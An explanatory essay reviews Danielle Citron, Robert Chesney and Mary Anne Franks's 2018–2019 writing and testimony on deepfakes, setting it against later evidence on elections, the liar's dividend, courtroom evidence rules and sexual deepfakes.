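# Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks on deepfakes: the 2018–2019 articles and congressional testimony

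## The 2018 article by Chesney and Citron: how deepfakes spread and whom they harm

A deepfake is a realistic video, audio recording or image, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from the screen name of a Reddit user who began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses in late 2017. Two American law professors, Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, were among the first legal scholars to warn at length about the consequences. An article by Citron and Robert Chesney circulated from July 2018, and an essay by Franks and Ari Waldman appeared in 2019. Citron also testified on the subject to the Intelligence Committee of the US House of Representatives on 13 June 2019.

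Citron and Franks had both worked on sexual images before they turned to deepfakes. In 2014 they published "Criminalizing Revenge Porn" in the Wake Forest Law Review, where they argued that states should criminalize distributing sexual images of people without their consent. They preferred the term nonconsensual pornography because many distributors are not seeking revenge. The term then meant genuine images. Both also worked with the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US non-profit that fights online abuse. By 2019 Franks was its president and Citron its vice president.

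Chesney, a national security law scholar at the University of Texas, had co-founded Lawfare, a website on law and security, where he and Citron first wrote about "deep fakes" (their spelling) on 21 February 2018. They made a fuller argument in *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron 2018), a draft they dated 14 July and posted a week later on SSRN, an online archive of working papers. The California Law Review published the final version in December 2019. In the draft, Chesney and Citron expected fakes that would be "increasingly convincing" and "nearly impossible to debunk"; they dropped the second phrase from the published version.

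### How people made deepfakes in 2018, and how they make them now

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings. These start out random, and training adjusts them example by example. Chesney and Citron focus mainly on one way of training such networks, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator produces a sample meant to resemble a collection of real images, and the discriminator scores how well it does so. The generator's settings are then adjusted in response to the score, and it produces another sample. The discriminator improves too, so the generator has to meet a rising standard. This cycle runs far faster than a person could grade the results.

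The programs that caused the alarm were simpler. Face-swap tools like FakeApp mostly used an autoencoder, in which one network learns to compress two people's faces into a shared code for expression and pose, and a separate network for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the code. When the second person's network is given the first person's code, it produces the second person's face with the first person's expressions. Making a video this way took effort. A New York Times reporter who followed FakeApp's instructions used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a video that Chesney and Citron call semi-realistic. He needed help from someone with experience to make a better one.

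Most image and video generators now use a different method, diffusion. Developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a typed description. The developer does the heavy training once and pays for it. The user often needs only a single portrait or a few seconds of speech, rather than a thousand photographs. The street magician who cloned President Biden's voice for a robocall in January 2024 told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Since then, video generators have been developed that can also produce matching speech. In Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026), the Georgetown election scholar Thessalia Merivaki judged false content easier to make and circulate than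 one or two years earlier.

Chesney and Citron correctly predicted that user-friendly deepfake tools would reach the public whatever anyone did to stop them. Their reasoning did not depend on which kind of network prevailed. They borrowed it from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, who argued in *The Future of Violence* that dangerous technologies spread unless they need a scarce input that a government can guard. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but deepfakes need only knowledge and data, and the academics and companies who hold the knowledge have strong reasons to publish or sell it.

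### Why a fake travels

Chesney and Citron begin their account of how deepfakes spread with the decline of gatekeepers. A few broadcasters and publishers once decided what reached a mass audience, but platforms now let anyone try to reach one, with little screening for accuracy. Chesney and Citron then point to three audience habits that help deepfakes spread.

Chesney and Citron give three reasons deepfakes spread. The first is the information cascade, in which people stop weighing what they know themselves, assume that others have checked a claim, and pass it on. Each person who does this makes the claim look better supported to the next. The second is that people notice, remember and share negative and novel news more readily than other news. The third is the filter bubble. People already seek out company and information that suit their beliefs, and ranking algorithms that favour what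 friends have endorsed push them further that way. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which those who had read false stories almost never read the fact-checks that might have corrected them.

Chesney and Citron rely on research into false news on Twitter for their point about the appeal of novelty, but they get two details wrong. They describe 126,000 stories shared from 2006 to 2010, in which falsehoods reached people ten times faster than accurate reports. The research is by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, whose paper *The spread of true and false news online* appeared in Science in March 2018. They used data from 2006 to 2017 and found that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. They also found that falsehood reached a depth of 19 successive retweets nearly ten times faster than the truth reached a depth of 10, and Chesney and Citron probably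 merged the two findings. Chesney and Citron correctly report that falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, and that people rather than automated accounts were responsible for the difference.

The slips do not change the direction of the finding, but its limited scope is a larger concern. Vosoughi and colleagues sampled only stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated, which leaves out most ordinary accurate news, and they did not single out video. Chesney and Citron reasonably inferred, but did not show, that deepfakes would have the same advantage as false claims in general.

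Chesney and Citron's opening example supports their argument less than it seems to. In March 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Chesney and Citron write that the fake went viral. But Westling (2019) pointed out in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* that it had drawn about 5,000 likes and shares before it was exposed, while one tweet debunking it drew more than 350,000. Chesney and Citron concede that the circumstances were lucky, because the genuine picture was easy to find, journalists were already watching, and the forgery was poor. A private person whom no journalist follows would have had only the poor quality of the forgery in their favor, and better tools have since removed that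 advantage.

### The harms, and the moment of decision

Chesney and Citron divide the harms into those that fall on particular people or organisations and those that fall on society. The first kind includes exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means taking something from the victim, such as money through blackmail or a ransom for a kidnapping that never happened, or the use of their face and body in a sexual deepfake. Chesney and Citron expected sexual deepfakes to harm mainly women. Sabotage means damaging someone's prospects, as when an employer finds a fake video of an applicant shouting racist abuse, or a rival releases a fake video of a company's chief executive during merger talks.

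For society they list eight harms, most of them with invented scenarios.

| Harm to society | Example or mechanism in the article |
|---|---|
| Distorted democratic debate | Manufactured "facts" keep people arguing over whether a problem exists at all |
| Manipulated elections | A damaging fake of a candidate appears just before the vote |
| Lost trust in institutions | FBI agents seem to plot against a member of the Trump family |
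| Deeper social divisions | A police officer seems to shoot an unarmed person while using slurs |
| Danger to public safety | A health official seems to order the cover-up of an Ebola outbreak |
| Damage to diplomacy | An inflammatory fake appears in the middle of a summit |
| Damage to national security | American soldiers seem to kill civilians, and provoke attacks on others |
| Weakened journalism | Newsrooms hold back genuine footage for fear of a hoax |

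Chesney and Citron add a ninth harm of a different kind, which they call the "liar's dividend." Public awareness of deepfakes benefits wrongdoers by making genuine recordings easier to dismiss.

Several of these harms involve a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they cannot take back. Suppose a compromising video of a leading basketball prospect appears as the professional draft begins. Cautious teams pass him over. An hour later the video turns out to be fake, but the other picks stand, and he has lost millions of dollars. Similarly, someone trying to sway an election wants to release a fake early enough for it to circulate before the vote, but too late for the candidate to disprove it. The harm therefore depends less on how long a fake fools people than on whether it is exposed before they decide, and even a perfect forensic test would be of little use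 if the result came afterward.

Chesney and Citron's real-world example is from the 2017 French presidential election, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them all. The operation failed because the attack was easy to trace, Macron's staff had planted decoys, the altered papers were dull, and the release left time for rebuttal. Chesney and Citron argue that a more careful attacker with a convincing video could have done better. They also argue that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", a prediction that no single election can refute because it gives no date.

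Chesney and Citron acknowledge that the technology has real benefits. Teachers could show historical figures addressing a class, or redub a scene from a war film to pose different versions of a problem in the law of war. Film-makers had already recreated the late Peter Cushing for a Star Wars film, and satirists could use the same techniques. People who have lost their speech to paralysis could speak in their own voices again. In 2024, a Californian candidate with laryngitis did something similar, openly using a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Such uses are one reason Chesney and Citron oppose an outright ban.

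### Detection, agencies and the life log

An effective detector would solve much of the problem, but in 2018 nobody had one. Chesney and Citron cite Hany Farid, the computer scientist behind a widely used tool for blocking images of child abuse, who said that forensic software that could conclusively tell real from fake was decades away because a determined forger can build countermeasures into the fake. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was running a contest between forgers and detectors, and its own project manager was doubtful. Systems that certify a recording at its source looked more promising but worked only for particular products. Chesney and Citron also recognized that detection on the big platforms would not help a victim when the fake circulates among a few acquaintances, or persuade viewers who want to believe it.

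Detectors have since become good enough for research. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* used one on 187,778 posts with images. A newsroom judging a single clip on election eve cannot tolerate the errors that a survey of that size can. Certification has also advanced, with an industry standard for attaching a signed history to a file and hidden watermarks in the output of some generators. Neither shows whether an unmarked file is authentic.

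Chesney and Citron expected little from federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive commerce, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephone lines, and the Federal Election Commission oversees campaign money. Most deepfakes fall outside all three areas. The fake Biden call was an exception because it came by telephone, and the FCC fined the consultant responsible $6 million under rules that predate voice cloning. Chesney and Citron suggested responding to foreigners beyond the reach of American courts with economic sanctions and, in some settings, covert or military action.

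Chesney and Citron's most unusual forecast was that prominent people might pay for an "immutable life log", a continuous, tamper-proof record of where they were and what they said. If someone faked evidence of what they did, the log could serve as an alibi. Chesney and Citron saw this as a danger because the log would record everyone its owner met and give the company storing it an extraordinary amount of information about each customer. Once some people had logs, employers might also start to distrust those without one. Wearable recorders that transcribe their owner's day did go on sale in the 2020s, but their makers sold them mainly as memory aids.

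### The election warning against the record

Westling, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the sceptical case in a written statement to the House committee for the hearing at which Citron testified. He began with Photoshop, noting that Newsweek predicted in 1990 that digital editing would mean governments with something to hide no longer had to fear photographers. Instead the public learned that pictures can be faked, newspapers adopted codes of ethics, and the Los Angeles Times fired a photographer who had merged two images from Iraq. Congress passed no major law, and Westling thought it hadn't needed to. He wanted Congress to educate the public so that people would adjust sooner.

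He also argues that people judge a post by who shared it and whether it fits what they already think, and that they need little persuading. In one experiment, almost 30 percent of subjects came to "remember", wholly or partly, an event that researchers had made up. If a story alone can do that, realism adds little. Weeks earlier, millions had shared a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk. The video was a cheapfake, which is misleading media made by ordinary editing without machine learning.

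Westling agrees with Chesney and Citron that bias and trust are important, but disagrees with them about whether realistic video changes the outcome. His argument is strongest for political falsehoods, where the audience's loyalties are already fixed. It has little bearing on the sports draft, where the teams have no loyalties to sway them and cannot check the video in time. It has no bearing on sexual deepfakes, which harm the victim even when every viewer knows they are fake.

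In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in Wired magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In one catalogue of false claims about the US election, cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people willing to believe false content are scarce, and that AI does not supply them. They expressly exclude sexual images and the liar's dividend from this conclusion.

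Wired's database includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it may have many gaps. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes a consensus that deceptive use was not widespread, but warns that this consensus rests on partial evidence. Deepfakes also raised concerns when they deceived nobody. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used a video in which the dictator Suharto appeared to endorse its candidates. Viewers must have known that Suharto had died in 2008, but NPR (2024) cited the video in a report on how such material had polluted public debate.

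Two incidents came close to the election-eve scenario. Two days before the New Hampshire primary, the Biden robocall told Democrats there not to vote; the press exposed it at once and Biden won. In Slovakia, in September 2023, a fake recording of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka discussing vote-rigging appeared during the legal pause in campaigning before the vote, when it was hardest to reply. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss. Makers of deepfakes do seem to time them to elections. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026) found that in the 2024 US presidential race, the number of deepfakes and the response to them rose before key election events. In Canada's 2025 election, deepfakes made up 5.86 percent of election-related images, but the harmful ones drew only 0.12 percent of views. The more realistic fabrications attracted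 more engagement, which counts against Westling's argument.

*Don't Panic Yet*, a long review that the Knight institute also published, draws on research into ordinary campaigning to argue that the effects should be small. Across 40 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. In another trial, some 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal results. None of these experiments tested a deepfake, and even a minimal effect can decide a close race. Still, anyone who expects a fake video to swing an election has to explain why it would have more effect than hundreds of advertisements did.

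By 2026 the R Street Institute had grown more cautious. Its *AI and Elections* repeated that the effects in 2024 had fallen far short of the fears, but raised the possibility that better tools would make the midterms different. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. The $187 million covers every kind of AI-generated advertisement, not only deepfakes. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. Shortly before the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with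 AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule governed the use of AI in politics.

Chesney and Citron had imagined a foreign intelligence service or a lone saboteur secretly releasing a deepfake just before an election. The best-known case of 2026 was instead an advertisement that the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released in March, eight months before the vote. In it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), an artificial James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, stood before a Texas flag, recited a line about "radicalised white men" and then murmured his approval. The line came from Talarico's old posts, but he had never filmed the performance. Because a national party can buy distribution, the case also weakens one of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments, that false content is limited by how hard it is to distribute.

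Talarico won. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. One victory is weak evidence, because nobody knows what Talarico's margin would have been without the fakes, but it is consistent with the experiments on advertising and the record of 2024. Nobody has yet documented an election that a deepfake decided. By September 2026, the experts in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, worried both that voters would fall for fakes and that they would stop believing what is real.

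## The liar's dividend: the 2018 idea and later tests of it

Unlike most of the harms in *Deep Fakes*, which arise when people believe something false, the liar's dividend arises when they refuse to believe something true. Chesney and Citron describe two ways a person could use the technology to escape blame for something they really did. The first is to fabricate evidence, such as an altered video that seems to contradict the accusation. They call this high-risk, though less so where the press is not involved and nobody on the other side has the skill to expose the forgery. The second, which needs no technical skill, is to denounce a genuine recording as a deepfake. Later writers nearly always use the term for this kind of denial.

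The denial is plausible only to people who know that convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron therefore argue that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so warning people about fakes to protect them also helps liars.

Chesney and Citron expected denials to work well in the United States because distrust of the news was already high and President Trump routinely dismissed damaging reports as "fake news." People also tend to accept what pleases them, and the existence of deepfakes gives them an excuse to ignore recordings that don't. They add that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, the people whose opinions are most prominent gain power, which suits authoritarian leaders. This last claim is the most speculative part of the argument and seems hard to test by experiment.

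### How much doubt is reasonable

Some doubt about video is sensible once fakes exist. An invented example, which is not Chesney and Citron's, shows how much. Suppose a viewer thinks it 30 percent likely that a politician took a bribe. Out of 1,000 such politicians, 300 would be guilty and 700 innocent. Suppose also that half of the guilty ones get caught on video, which makes 150 genuine videos. If someone fakes a bribe video of 0.5 percent of the innocent ones, there are 3.5 fakes, and the chance that a politician who appears in such a video is guilty is

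150 / (150 + 3.5) ≈ 98 percent.

If someone fakes a video of 10 percent of the innocent ones, there are 70 fakes, and the chance is

150 / (150 + 70) ≈ 68 percent.

When fakes really are that common, a viewer who is only 68 percent sure of a politician's guilt has made no mistake, and the video has still raised her estimate a lot, from 30 percent. Her doubt benefits guilty politicians, but it would be wrong to tell her to trust the video more. If the real figure is 0.5 percent and alarming news coverage has led her to assume 10 percent, she ends up 68 percent sure when she should be 98 percent sure, and the guilty politician benefits from that 30-point error. A viewer who thinks innocent politicians are faked as often as guilty ones are filmed learns nothing from the video and stays at 30 percent.

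A politician's denial that a damaging video is real gives viewers little information, because innocent and guilty politicians would both deny it. It helps the politician if it makes viewers think fakes are more common than they did before, or if it gives supporters a reason to believe what they already wanted to. It is much easier for researchers to measure whether doubt rises than to determine how much of that doubt is excessive, because nobody knows how often damaging videos are fake.

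### Whether warnings make people doubt real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the claim about education in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each half also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the genuine video by 0.73, so it did not help people tell them apart.

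The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip might have surprised them. Among those who received a general warning about deepfake technology, 34.6 percent thought the video was fake, compared with 24.2 percent of those who did not. The warning also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

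The warning appeared directly above the clip, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about that video. People might react less if they had read about deepfakes a month earlier, or more if they read about them every week. Ternovski and colleagues also caution that they tested only one alarmist message, so other kinds of education could do better.

An earlier British experiment found more uncertainty than deception. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed 2,005 people versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Two short versions left out the ending, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying Obama's voice. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 16 percent of all participants said yes and 33.2 percent said they did not know. Uncertainty was higher among those who saw the short versions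 (35.1 and 36.9 percent) than among those who saw the reveal (27.5 percent). People who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less, but the resulting effect of the short versions on trust was tiny, at −0.015 on a four-point scale. Some people may have said they did not know because they could not rule out that Obama had used the insult in private.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments with fake confessions. A general warning about deepfakes did not make participants more likely to say that the video was fake, but it did make them think the person less guilty. That was a good outcome, because the confessions were fake. However, it suggests that a warning can weaken a video's effect on people who never call it a deepfake. If the same thing happens with genuine videos, studies that measure only whether people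 call a video fake will underestimate the liar's dividend.

Citron had considered the problem of education before any of these results appeared. At the June 2019 hearing, Representative Terri Sewell of Alabama asked her what to do about politicians who are recorded committing an illegal act and call the recording a deepfake. According to the transcript, Citron replied that people often asked her and Chesney whether they should stop educating the public, and that the answer was "absolutely not." She said public education should also cover the liar's dividend, so that people expect wrongdoers to exploit the existence of deepfakes. She wanted the public to become "skeptical without being nihilistic." In the bribe example, such a viewer would have a roughly accurate idea of how common fakes are.

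The experiments support Citron's diagnosis better than her remedy. Ternovski and colleagues used the incomplete kind of warning she had criticised, which mentioned fakes but not people who falsely claim that a recording is fake. None of these experiments taught participants about both. Doing so might well make people warier of denials, but they would still need a way to tell whether the video or the denial was false. Ternovski and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of training somewhat improved people's ability to spot deepfakes, depending on their digital literacy and party loyalty. The British result is also encouraging, because viewers who learned how one video had been made were less uncertain about it, although they were no less likely to believe the insult was real.

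### Whether false denials pay

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the effect of a politician's denial. (Neither Schiff is Adam Schiff, who chaired the 2019 hearing.) They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about, or in two experiments watched, a real incident in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most then saw a reply that the researchers had written in the politician's name. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. In four experiments, a control group saw no reply.

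Both replies raised support for the politician when they responded to written reports. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. Three of the four tests with video showed no clear gain. In the other, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

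Chesney and Citron were worried about recordings, but the denials worked mainly against text, which people could dismiss as false long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dividend may therefore be little more than what politicians have always gained by lying. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also suggest that plain denials may have become more effective now that people trust so little of what they read.

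The exception from 2022 could be an early sign that Chesney and Citron were right about public awareness. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes was 22 percent in the first experiment and 8 percent in November 2022. But the later experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different company. The appeal to uncertainty, which depends most directly on the idea that anything could be fake, still did not work against video.

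It is also unclear how the denials worked. When participants in one experiment were asked whether the politician had "really said" the offensive words, denials reduced the share who believed so from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. A single denial did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, so these results don't support the fear that each false denial makes the next one easier. In another experiment by the same team, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

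A survey cannot reproduce what happens after a real denial, when reporters look for witnesses, a second recording may turn up, and supporters repeat the denial for weeks. The experiments also used politicians who had left office, removed the news organisations' branding, and measured what people said they would do rather than how they voted. The results for video may be the most outdated, because viewers in 2026 have much less reason to think that video is hard to fake than viewers did in 2021.

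Newer evidence has not settled the question. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) called earlier findings on recordings inconclusive and ran their own experiment with genuine videos of politicians whose speech sounded slurred. Some participants saw the politician apologise, and others saw a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* reports just over 180 participants. With about 90 people in each group, a study could easily miss an effect as small as the one Schiff and colleagues found in 2022.

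### Denials in public life

In *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Citron (2019) gave two examples from Trump. He had cast doubt on an NBC interview in which he linked his firing of the FBI director James Comey to the Russia investigation, and on the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about grabbing women. He had already apologised publicly for the tape in 2016. Citron did not think the denials had succeeded, but she argued that people might have believed them if the public had been more aware of deepfakes.

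Other cases are older than the word "deepfake." In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes," although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Voters re-elected him in 2019, but that does not show they believed him. Also in 2017, Spain's foreign minister dismissed photos of police violence in Catalonia as fake.

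People other than the accused can also dismiss evidence as fake. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* extends the definition to supporters who cast doubt on evidence that contradicts their worldview. When Trump posted a video in January 2021 conceding the election, some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup, according to Schiff and colleagues. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping, relying on an officer's "naked eye." Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and prosecutors later admitted they could not prove the video was fake.

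Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, cite two cases from 2024. Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, and in Britain people accused a real parliamentary candidate, Mark Matlock of Reform UK, of being generated by AI. The online encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* cites a New York Times report from March 2026 about a "proof of life" video that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted amid doubts fed by AI. Matlock and Netanyahu had to prove something true to people who knew how easily it could be faked, which is the opposite of using such doubts to escape blame.

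Most of the documented denials failed, at least with journalists and experts, but the documented cases probably understate how effective denials are. A case is documented only once somebody has shown that the recording was genuine, so completely successful denials are left out because people still believe those recordings were fake.

People may judge a disputed recording by their views of its source or the person recorded rather than by looking for signs of AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet in Sudan that contained an AI-generated recording. Distrust of the source appeared in 37 percent of the comments and support for the person recorded in 15.1 percent, while only 10.3 percent raised the possibility of AI. The commenters who rejected the recording were right, but often for reasons that would have led them to reject a genuine one too.

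### Disputed recordings in court

Courts have so far been unreceptive to unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed while using its Autopilot system, wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. In a tentative ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later, so no jury considered the recordings. The lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, also suggested that evidence against his client might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted Reffitt on every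 count.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules has considered adding Rule 901(c), a stricter procedure for alleged deepfakes. The person challenging the recording would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of AI fabrication. If they did, the party offering the recording would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Tesla's argument would have failed at the first step, because its lawyers offered no evidence that any particular recording was fake.

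In 2025 the committee decided to keep this draft in reserve, and that August it published a different proposal, Rule 707, for comment. Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence, such as a computer analysis, that a party offers without an expert. It does not cover disputes over whether a recording is a deepfake, which federal judges in 2026 still decide under the existing rules. On the normal timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

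A denial can be useful in court even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander faced with a video of an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to spend time and money authenticating a genuine recording. A requirement like the first step of Rule 901(c) would limit this tactic, but it could also hurt an honest defendant who cannot afford an expert to show that a recording is fake.

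Diamantis and colleagues are more optimistic about trials. They assume the worst case, in which nobody can tell a fake recording from a genuine one by examining it, and argue that courts have long coped with similar problems. Witnesses can lie, and photographs were easy to falsify in the early twentieth century, so lawyers learned to test evidence against its context. Jurors can do the same with video if they hear where it came from and what else supports it. Diamantis and colleagues expect the public to develop similar habits, but that is harder to support, because a juror hears both sides before deciding, while someone who sees a clip and a denial online may never find out what a reporter or forensic expert later learned.

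## Sexual deepfakes and free speech: the 2019 essay by Franks and Waldman

In 2018 people used deepfake tools mostly to make pornography. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron describe a Reddit forum, since closed, that drew more than 100,000 users with fake sex videos of famous women. Private women were at risk too. A user of the chat service Discord said he had made a "pretty good" video of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Chesney and Citron predicted that most victims would be women, because most victims of cyberstalking and nonconsensual pornography already were. They expected victims to feel humiliated and afraid, and to lose work, because employers search for applicants' names online and find it safer to hire someone else.

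In *Sexual Privacy* (Yale Law Journal, 2019), Citron linked sexual deepfakes to older abuses such as hidden cameras in bedrooms and photographs taken up women's skirts. By sexual privacy she means the norms that govern who may see a person's body or learn about their intimate life. Deepfakes are an awkward case because American privacy law lets people sue over the disclosure of a private fact or intrusion into a private place, and a fake made from public photographs involves neither. Citron answers that the makers "hijack people's sexual and intimate identities" by deciding how a woman appears sexually to others, which should be her decision.

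Some feminist scholars had objected that punishing people who post nude images would teach women to be ashamed of their bodies. Citron replied that such laws protect people's choice of who sees them naked, whatever they think about nudity.

Franks addressed the free-speech side of the problem with Ari Waldman, then at New York Law School. Both spoke at a Maryland Law Review symposium on 1 February 2019, where Citron gave the keynote and called law "a modest and blunt tool," according to the University of Maryland's *Legal Scholars Dive into Implications of Deep Fakes*. In their seven-page essay *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, Franks and Waldman (2019) attack three beliefs that they attribute to civil libertarians and call delusions: that truth wins in an open "marketplace of ideas", that counterspeech is the best answer to harmful speech, and that even modest limits on speech end up silencing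 minorities and dissenters.

### Truth, corrections and images nobody can answer

The marketplace metaphor comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is whether an idea wins acceptance in competition with others. Franks and Waldman reply that deliberate deception hinders the search for truth, and that false and misleading material commonly drowns out the truth.

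Franks and Waldman's evidence for the second point is thin. One source they cite is a news report on a Pew survey, in which nine in ten Democrats but only 63 percent of Republicans recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement. This result suggests that a false belief can last, but it does not show that people rarely hear the truth. The Twitter study by Vosoughi and colleagues would have been better evidence.

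On counterspeech, Franks and Waldman write that corrections "often backfire" because of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing or hearing it several times. The psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated the effect in 1977 by having students rate the same plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The repeated statements came to seem truer whether they were true or false, but nobody had told the students which ones were false. Franks and Waldman assume that repeating a claim to correct it has the same result. A 2007 review by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues gave this assumption some support. It described people who read a leaflet of myths and facts about flu vaccine and half an hour later misremembered some of the myths as facts.

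Later and larger studies have not supported this. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), tested corrections of false claims that people had never heard, where the danger should be greatest. A week after reading a correction, participants held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. Porter and Wood, in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and that most of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

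Franks and Waldman were therefore wrong that corrections often backfire. It would have been safer to say that corrections reach too few people, as in the Facebook study that Chesney and Citron cite.

Their next argument, which does not depend on the mistaken claim, is that a woman has "no real way to speak back" to a realistic sexual deepfake. They compare it to the publication of a genuine nude photograph, a home address or someone's sexual orientation. Such disclosures can be true, so the harm cannot depend on anyone holding a false belief. Even if the woman convinces every viewer that the video is fake, they have still watched a sex scene with her face in it, without her consent.

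George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, argues that even reputational harm can persist after people learn that a video is fake. She cites interviews by Victoria Rousay, in which one woman's employer fired her after seeing a deepfake of her, even though it was fake. In George's view, a "fake" label only describes how the video was made. Other lawyers think such a label would defeat a defamation suit, which requires a false statement of fact.

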